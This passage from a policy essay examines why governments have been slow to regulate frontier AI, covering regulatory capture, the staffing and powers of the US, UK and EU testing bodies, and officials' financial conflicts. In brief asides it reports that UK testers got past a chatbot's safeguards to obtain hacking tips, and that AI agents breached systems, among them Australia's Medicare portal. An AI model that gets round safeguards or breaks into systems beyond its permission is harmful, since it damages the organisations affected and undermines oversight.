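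Cowen advises watching spending on computing power, which kept growing while the companies talked about slowing down. Spending is a useful check on their public statements, but it doesn't distinguish well between their possible motives. A company that wants a common rule has to keep competing until the rule takes effect, and one that wants protection from rivals also needs chips. The spending is the strongest evidence against the idea that the leading companies expect a strict limit on the pace of AI development soon, but even companies that expected one could use the chips to serve customers.

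Cowen's account does fit the hostility among the leading companies, which ordinary protectionism leaves out. Companies that shared only an interest in excluding newcomers would have little reason to fund opposing sides in elections. If each leading company mainly fears the others, they will struggle to agree on rules even if all of them take the danger seriously, because each will seek a version that leaves it ahead.

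### Capture as an argument against rules

Opponents of regulation also use the theory of capture. Dickinson argues that new technology laws tend to entrench large companies and that courts should mostly rely on existing general law instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator could come under pressure from AI developers and from doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens. It notes that this process needn't be corrupt.

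These are reasonable warnings about how to design a regulator, but they don't by themselves show that having no regulator is better. Capture can also result in no rule at all, as the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared. Someone who rejects a safety law because companies might influence it has to compare that risk with the influence companies already have without the law.

Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that complain of capture when doing so suits their own interests, and their examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz. A firm that invests in AI start-ups may be right that a licensing law would hurt newcomers, but it would also profit from having no law. That motive, like Anthropic's, is a reason to check the firm's claim against the text of the bill.

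Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it. Officials would then need to be able to write technical rules without depending on the companies for every fact. Wei and colleagues accordingly recommend building technical expertise inside government and funding research with money from outside the industry.

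## Staffing, budgets and information as evidence of state capacity

Officials need their own experts to write technical rules without relying on the companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the U.S. Commerce Department agency that tests AI models, can afford few of them on its budget of $10 million a year, and it has no permanent director. If governments have done so little because they lack capacity, that lack should be visible in agencies like this one.

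Outsiders can observe several parts of a state's capacity: expert staff, money, legal powers, access to models and speed of decision. A government can be strong in one and weak in another. Britain has one of the largest government teams testing AI but can't order a developer to do anything. The European Union can order a developer to withdraw a model but has fewer people to judge whether a withdrawal is warranted.

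### Three agencies compared

| | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 34 extra AI posts requested for 2027 | 100 or more | More than 140, about 70 of them in its compliance and safety units |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Power to demand information | None | None | Yes, since August 2026 |
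| Power to stop a release | None | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American centre's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies about $80 million a year for Britain. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the British institute's budget at £360 million (about $480 million), which evidently covers several years.

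The American centre has also kept losing its leaders. One director lost his job within days of starting in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the centre's parent agency now runs the centre as well. The centre recently changed its name to include "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

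Low pay makes recruiting harder. British testers, apart from senior leaders, earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000). In Washington, the ordinary federal pay scale stops at $195,200, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Many of the British testers turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Britain still found about a hundred people willing to work for that pay, so low pay alone doesn't explain why the American centre is so small.

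### An agency's year and a company's hour

Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 add up to operating costs of about $17.6 billion, or $8 million an hour. The American centre's annual budget would cover these costs for about 75 minutes, and the British institute's for about ten hours.

This comparison overstates the problem, because Anthropic spends most of its money on training models and serving customers, which a testing agency doesn't have to do. The Institute for Progress estimates that the American centre could do everything the administration's 2025 AI plan assigns to it for $84 million a year, which is less than half a day of Anthropic's costs.

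Staff numbers may be a better guide to state capacity. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million pays for about 28 people if the centre buys nothing else. In November, Anthropic alone was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety work.

A government loan temporarily raises the centre's funds to about $15 million a year. For 2027, the administration has asked Congress for $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). This is close to the $26 million that the Institute for Progress considers enough for a minimal centre that can run basic tests but little else.

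### What testers can do without legal powers

The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its staff needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. They report the gaps to the developer, which tries to fix them. In April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The European Commission took two months to agree on access, even though it was about to gain legal powers.

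Expertise can produce safer products and quick public evidence even without a law. But the institute depends on what companies choose to share. It doesn't learn how they train their leading models, and it can't stop a release if it finds a serious flaw.

A testing agency can do little about an incident it hasn't heard of, as Australia's experience shows. The country had opened an AI security centre by May 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's November article "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach". The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

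The delay was at least two months, whereas New York's new law will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A similar duty in Australia would have helped if OpenAI knew about the breach. If OpenAI hadn't noticed it either, Australia needed better monitoring of its own systems, a different kind of capacity that has little to do with AI expertise.

Federal agencies had uneven access to Mythos. The Institute for Progress found that the agency defending America's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still didn't have it weeks after its release. When officials forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June, they reportedly relied on a tip from Amazon's chief executive and then demanded a guarantee that may have been impossible to give. Poor information probably made this intervention harsher and less well aimed, rather than preventing it.

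### How dependence can turn into capture

An agency that relies on a company's goodwill may start to protect that goodwill, even if its staff care only about safety. Suppose that publishing a damaging report on a model would prevent 10 accidents, but there is a 30% chance that the developer would respond by refusing the agency access to its next four models. If access to each of those models would let the agency prevent another 10 accidents, publishing would reduce the number it can expect to prevent later by 0.3 × 4 × 10 = 12. That is more than the 10 accidents the report would prevent, so the agency keeps it private.

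In this example, the company has limited what the public learns without bribing or persuading anyone, and perhaps without making a threat. If the law guaranteed access, the agency would lose nothing by publishing.

A developer can also influence an agency by choosing which facts to share. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) argues that closed models inherently limit what states can monitor, citing OpenAI's refusal to disclose GPT-4's size, the computing power behind it or how it was trained. The paper adds that companies can threaten to move elsewhere, which may deter governments from strict oversight.

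It's hard to tell whether any of this has happened in Britain. The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. This fits the example, but a safety agency also has good reason not to publish a method for extracting weapons instructions from a chatbot. The institute also published promptly on Mythos, which counts against the idea that dependence has silenced it.

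The American centre's silence is more suspicious. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, raised reports in June that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared that the centre might tone down its findings to suit the industry, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring it more money. The centre's page on the website of NIST, its parent agency, does list an assessment of a Chinese model released in June, so the restriction may apply mainly to American models.

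Even if it does, this might be political control rather than capture by the industry. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which a company trying to keep its overseer weak would be unlikely to do. But the centre is easy for a developer to support because it can't block a release. Its official tasks also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A larger budget could therefore pay for more independent testing or more resistance to Europe's rules.

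### Do governments with more expertise regulate more?

Britain and the EU suggest that a lack of experts is not what prevents regulation, since governments with more experts don't always have stricter rules. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and has built a strong technical team, but it still has little binding law on frontier models. The EU passed its AI Act first and hired most of its experts later. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, counted only about 85 people in the AI Office in December 2024, some 30 of them working on the Act. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called the office "massively understaffed".

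Two governments are too few to establish a general rule, and other differences between them may matter more. Europe has few frontier developers of its own, so strict rules put less domestic business at risk. The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That origin may have favoured voluntary testing over binding rules, though Sunak has said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The comparison does show that a government can pass a law before it has the experts to enforce it, or hire experts without a law in place.

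Expertise probably matters more once a law exists. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office's powers over general-purpose models build up in steps. The office can demand documents, then evaluate a model, with access to source code if necessary, and finally require the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. Withholding information carries the same maximum fine as breaking the AI Act's other duties for these models, 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

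The AI Office gained these powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office has already sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily and that the office judged them insufficient. The office has the legal power to threaten a fine when a company provides too little, whereas the British institute can only ask again.

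In November the Commission was still asking how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Three months of questions isn't unusually slow. When the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened proceedings within months but fined nobody in the first year, Christoph notes. But AI models change faster than social networks, so a developer may have replaced the model before the office reaches a decision.

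More staff would remove only some of the obstacles. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's exemption for research puts testing outside the office's authority, and these break-ins happened during tests. If the lawyers are right, only a change in the law would give the office the power it needs, however many staff it hired.

An open letter that Uuk describes argues that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, so the EU must be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. This work takes specialists, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The AI Office's two main enforcement units had 71 people between them in August and expect about 40 more posts during 2027, which would bring the total to about 111, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as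 Commission Expands Staffing*. One report that Christoph cites recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

### Are weak agencies a cause of passivity or a result?

Governments decide how much capacity to have, so an agency may be weak simply because the government doesn't want to regulate. An $84 million centre would be a small expense for the United States, costing about as much as one F-35 fighter jet. By the Institute for Progress's figures, the administration could cover the missing $69 million without waiting for Congress by moving about 9% of the flexible money in NIST's main research account. If the United States spent as large a share of its government budget on testing AI as Britain does, the centre would get $850 million a year.

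No one important has argued that the centre has enough funding. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, and that the White House science director agreed it would benefit from more resources. In June a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to establish the centre permanently in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre's funding was still $10 million in November.

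Some of the centre's weaknesses come from decisions rather than a lack of money, including the dismissal of a director within days and the reported instruction not to publish. The administration's April budget request had included $5 million for research on frontier models and for publishing evaluations of them. If the reports in Senator Budd's letter are right, officials told the centre to stop work for which they had just requested funds.

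The best defence of the capacity explanation is that a government without experts may not realise that it needs them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes a version of this argument in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, claiming that the government lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to see important AI trends coming. Weak capacity and passivity could then sustain each other, since officials who don't see a danger won't pay for people to look for it. This explanation was stronger before 2026. By autumn 2026, officials had seen AI agents break into real companies, and the president had announced a task force.

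Capacity also takes time to build. Britain took more than two years to assemble its team, and the EU won't fill all its new posts before the end of 2027. A government in a crisis has to rely on the experts it already has, even if it could have hired more several years earlier. Weak capacity is therefore a reasonable explanation for the confusion in Washington in June 2026.

Limited state capacity is a poor explanation for the lack of a federal safety law. Enforcing limits on dangerous capabilities takes a lot of expertise, but requiring developers to report serious incidents takes very little, and Congress could copy the wording from California or New York law. This requirement would also give a small agency information that companies now provide only voluntarily.

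## Financial interests of officials as evidence of corruption

An official with enough staff and information to write a rule may still have a private reason not to. Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a July letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that President Trump made roughly $1.4 billion from cryptocurrency in 2025. Part of his family's crypto income came from a company backed by an Emirati sheikh who wanted American AI chips. Trump's main AI adviser kept hundreds of technology investments while he helped write AI policy. These interests give both men a possible motive to use public office for private gain, but they don't prove that either did.

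### Bribes, conflicts of interest and donations

Suppose a building inspector approves an unsafe block of flats. If the builder paid her $10,000 to approve it, she took a bribe. If she secretly owned a tenth of the building, she had an undisclosed conflict of interest. If she told the mayor about her share and he let her inspect the building anyway, he waived the conflict. If the builder donated to the mayor's campaign and then got a meeting to ask for a quick inspection, the donation bought access, which is often lawful.

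In each case, an investigator can attribute the approval to money only by showing a benefit, a decision and a link between them. The link is usually the hardest to show, because the investigator must establish that the inspector would have refused without the money.

Under American criminal law, an official who takes money in exchange for an official act commits bribery even if he would have done it anyway, so a conviction doesn't prove that money changed a policy. Money can also change a policy without a crime. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a Virginia governor who had accepted about $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman, holding that arranging a meeting is not by itself an official act. The main criminal law on conflicts of interest doesn't cover the president.

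Inaction is harder to trace to money than action is. Someone who blames corruption for a missing safety rule has to show that the rule would otherwise have passed and that an official with a financial stake stopped it.

### The adviser with 449 AI investments

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency until he resigned in March 2026, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*. He was a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days a year. When Trump chose him, Fortune (2024) reported that he wouldn't have to sell his assets but would have to stay out of matters that could affect them.

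The White House then waived much of that duty. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the crypto waiver of March 2025, which let Sacks work on "particular matters of general applicability", meaning rules for a whole industry rather than decisions about one company. A separate waiver covered AI, and both described his remaining investments as "not so substantial" that they would influence his work. According to another letter released by the Senate Banking Committee, his private stakes in crypto companies made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets. That could still be a lot of money, since 3.8% of a $1 billion portfolio is $38 million.

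The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held directly or through his firm, Craft Ventures. At least 449 were in companies with ties to AI. His filings listed 438 of these as software or hardware companies, although they promoted themselves as AI businesses or offered AI services. Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million in crypto positions, and he was disposing of stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI. His spokeswoman called the conflict-of-interest story false and said the job had cost him money.

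Kathleen Clark, a scholar of government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replied that the Office of Government Ethics had approved them. That approval is less reassuring because Trump had fired the office's director a month before the crypto waiver. In September 2025, the Office of Sen. Warren (2025) released a letter asking whether Sacks had exceeded his 130-day limit. Neither Clark's opinion nor the letter's question is the finding of an inquiry.

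The decisions are well documented. Sacks worked to remove limits on chip exports, negotiated a deal to send 500,000 AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, and helped shape the December 2025 order against state AI laws. The size of any benefit is unknown because his filings leave out the value of his remaining stakes and the dates of his sales. His spokeswoman said none of his holdings gained from the Emirati deal.

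Sacks had stakes in 449 AI-related companies and would have gained from almost any policy that helped the industry, so the match between his policies and his portfolio is weak evidence of his motives. He had spent decades investing in technology, and a sincere belief that it should grow freely could explain both the investments and the policies.

Sacks's resignation is a rough test of whether he had been holding the administration back. Within three months of his leaving, it had set up a voluntary review of new models and forced two of Anthropic's offline, as one might expect if he had been. However, models had also just become much better at hacking, which would have alarmed officials whoever advised them. Sacks also kept some influence as co-chair of the president's science council, and Congress passed no AI safety law after he left.

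### The Emirati stake in the Trump family's company

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that Trump founded with his sons in 2024. Four days before Trump's inauguration, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan signed a contract to buy 49% of it for $500 million. Tahnoon is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and chairs both G42, the country's leading AI company, and the investment fund MGX. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later. Weiss (2026) reported in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* that World Liberty confirmed it to Fortune.

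About $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities, and at least $31 million went to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026) cites these figures from the Journal. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's financial disclosure shows two of his companies made nearly $263 million from the sale. The form doesn't name the buyers, as the newsletter writer Molly White pointed out, so readers could connect that income to the Emirates only because journalists had already exposed the deal.

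How much of the money was a favour depends on what the stake was worth. The sheikh paid $500 million for 49%, which valued the whole company at about $1 billion when the company had little to sell except its own crypto token. If the stake was worth $300 million, he overpaid by $200 million. If it was worth $500 million, the Trumps sold it at a fair price, although finding a willing buyer can still be a benefit.

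MGX also invested $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance and paid with USD1, a World Liberty token pegged to the dollar. The issuer of such a token can invest the dollars that back it and keep the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year. Binance's chief executive said MGX had chosen to use USD1.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tahnoon's representatives agree to buy 49% of World Liberty | Company admits the sale |
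| May 2025 | Eric Trump announces that MGX will pay Binance in USD1 | Public statement |
| May 2025 | The US and the Emirates agree to cooperate on AI | Official record |
| July 2025 | US officials hold up chip sales over fears about China | News report |
| November 2025 | The US authorises chip exports to Emirati and Saudi companies | News report |
| July 2026 | The US lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence | Official record |
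| October 2026 | A lawsuit says Trump profited illegally from the Emirati deals | Allegation |

World Liberty said any claim that the sale affected decisions on chips was "100% false". Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026) quotes the president as saying "I don't know about it" and reports that he said his sons were handling the business. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026) reports the White House's response that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children. A person close to Witkoff told the newspaper that Witkoff had been briefed on the G42 negotiations but had not taken part.

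The trust is a weak safeguard because Trump still benefits from what his children earn for it. He said he didn't know about the sale. If true, that could be a defense of the May 2025 agreement, but not of the July 2026 rule, because reporters had asked him about the stake five months before the rule came out.

Warren's charge of "corruption, plain and simple" is an allegation, as are the claims in an October lawsuit that a shareholder of Circle, which issues a rival token, filed in the company's name. Henderson (2026), in *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*, reports that the suit accuses Trump and World Liberty of "corruptly profiting". It relies on the Constitution's ban on federal officials accepting payments from foreign states without the consent of Congress. 채 (2026), in *서클 주주가 트럼프를 고소했다…UAE 20억 달러 거래로 USDC가 밀렸다는 주장*, reports that the shareholder claims Circle lost up to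 $82 million a year, while Circle says it neither started nor joined the case. Courts never settled similar claims from Trump's first term because the Supreme Court ended them as moot after he left office.

Official inquiries have produced little so far. Two senators asked the State Department's watchdog to investigate Sacks and Witkoff, but it replied in December 2025 without committing to an investigation, Middle East Eye reported. In July 2026, the export official Jeffrey Kessler testified that he had never discussed the Emirati restrictions with World Liberty or the president's family. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026), he didn't answer when a lawmaker asked whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had. World Liberty and the White House were still denying any conflict of interest when IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions*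 (2026) appeared on 26 November.

### Whether the Emirates would have got the chips anyway

The benefit and the decisions are both on record, so the dispute is over whether the benefit influenced the decisions. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which contains the July rule, justifies it by the country's military cooperation, its help in the war with Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Jerusalem Post. American companies also wanted the sales. Analysts estimated that Nvidia could make up to $200 billion from the 2025 deal, 400 times what the sheikh paid for his stake.

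The rule is also narrower than some headlines suggested. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, it widens exceptions for recipients the government has approved by name but doesn't abolish licences. Eight American companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, got the same licence-free access to chips as G42. G42 will lose this access in April 2027 unless it becomes an American company or the government renews its approval.

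Other evidence makes the rule look less like ordinary diplomacy. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* cites five unnamed people as saying that the administration went ahead despite security warnings from Commerce Department staff. In an August letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren wrote that the Emirates is the only country in its new trade category that belongs to no international export control group. The rule also promises favourable treatment for MGX, so it helps both G42 and MGX, which Tahnoon chairs. But the two are so central to Emirati AI that almost any agreement would have helped them.

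The delays are some evidence against a simple exchange. In July 2025, six months after the sheikh's purchase, American officials were still holding up the chips because they feared China would get access to them, Middle East Eye reported. A buyer who had paid for a decision would presumably have wanted it sooner, though a president who wanted to help could still have met resistance from his own officials. The November authorisation also covered Saudi companies, which had no reported stake in World Liberty. This suggests that approval may not have depended on such a stake, but the Trump family also has business interests in Saudi Arabia, where it has licensed its name to property projects.

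JURIST's *Trump disclosure reveals repeated lapses under ethics laws* quotes a separate allegation that Trump bought up to $1 million of Nvidia stock a week before his administration loosened the rules on selling the company's chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that an outside manager had handled the trading. If the shares had risen by 20%, Trump would have gained at most $200,000, compared with his $1.4 billion from crypto. The timing may deserve an investigation, but such a small gain is a poor explanation for a major change in trade policy.

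### Why missing proof settles little

People who trade favours have good reason to leave no record, so a lack of proof is weak evidence of innocence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a deal was corrupt, and that reporters would find proof of a corrupt deal only one time in ten. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) = 18%

If investigators with the power to demand emails and sworn testimony would find proof in eight of ten cases where corruption existed, their failure to find any would lower the chance of corruption to about 5%. The senators and representatives who wrote the letters belong to the minority party and can't issue subpoenas on their own, so the absence of a finding lowers the chance by less. The absence of criminal charges is even weaker evidence against corruption, because the Justice Department's policy is not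 to prosecute a sitting president.

Secrecy is weak evidence of guilt because private companies often keep their investors' names confidential, whether or not they have anything to hide. Suspicious timing also needs careful interpretation. When an official's family has many foreign deals and the government makes many decisions, some of them will fall close together by chance.

### How much private gain could explain

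Even if the sheikh's money did secure the chips, that would explain an export decision, not the absence of safety rules. The sale could speed up the race by giving developers more computing power, but it did not require Congress to reject audits or incident reports. Of these decisions, the December order against state AI laws is the most closely tied to government inaction on safety, and Sacks's investments are a possible motive for it. But Congress also passed no binding safety law in 2023 or 2024, before Sacks took office and before the Emirati purchase.

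Comparisons between countries don't suggest that corruption is the main cause either. In Transparency International's 2024 index, which scores how clean experts and business people consider each country's public sector, Britain received 71 out of 100, the United States 65 and China 43. If cleaner governments regulated AI sooner, Britain would be expected to have binding rules before China, but China has binding rules for public AI services while Britain relies on voluntary testing. Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, however, and the index measures general reputation rather than the conduct of officials who oversee AI.

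France had a milder conflict of interest. Cédric O, its digital minister until 2022, later advised the French AI developer Mistral, held shares in it, and argued publicly against strict European rules for AI models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. O had a financial reason to want light rules, but he no longer held office, and all three governments had an obvious interest in protecting European developers. The European Union still adopted binding rules the following year.
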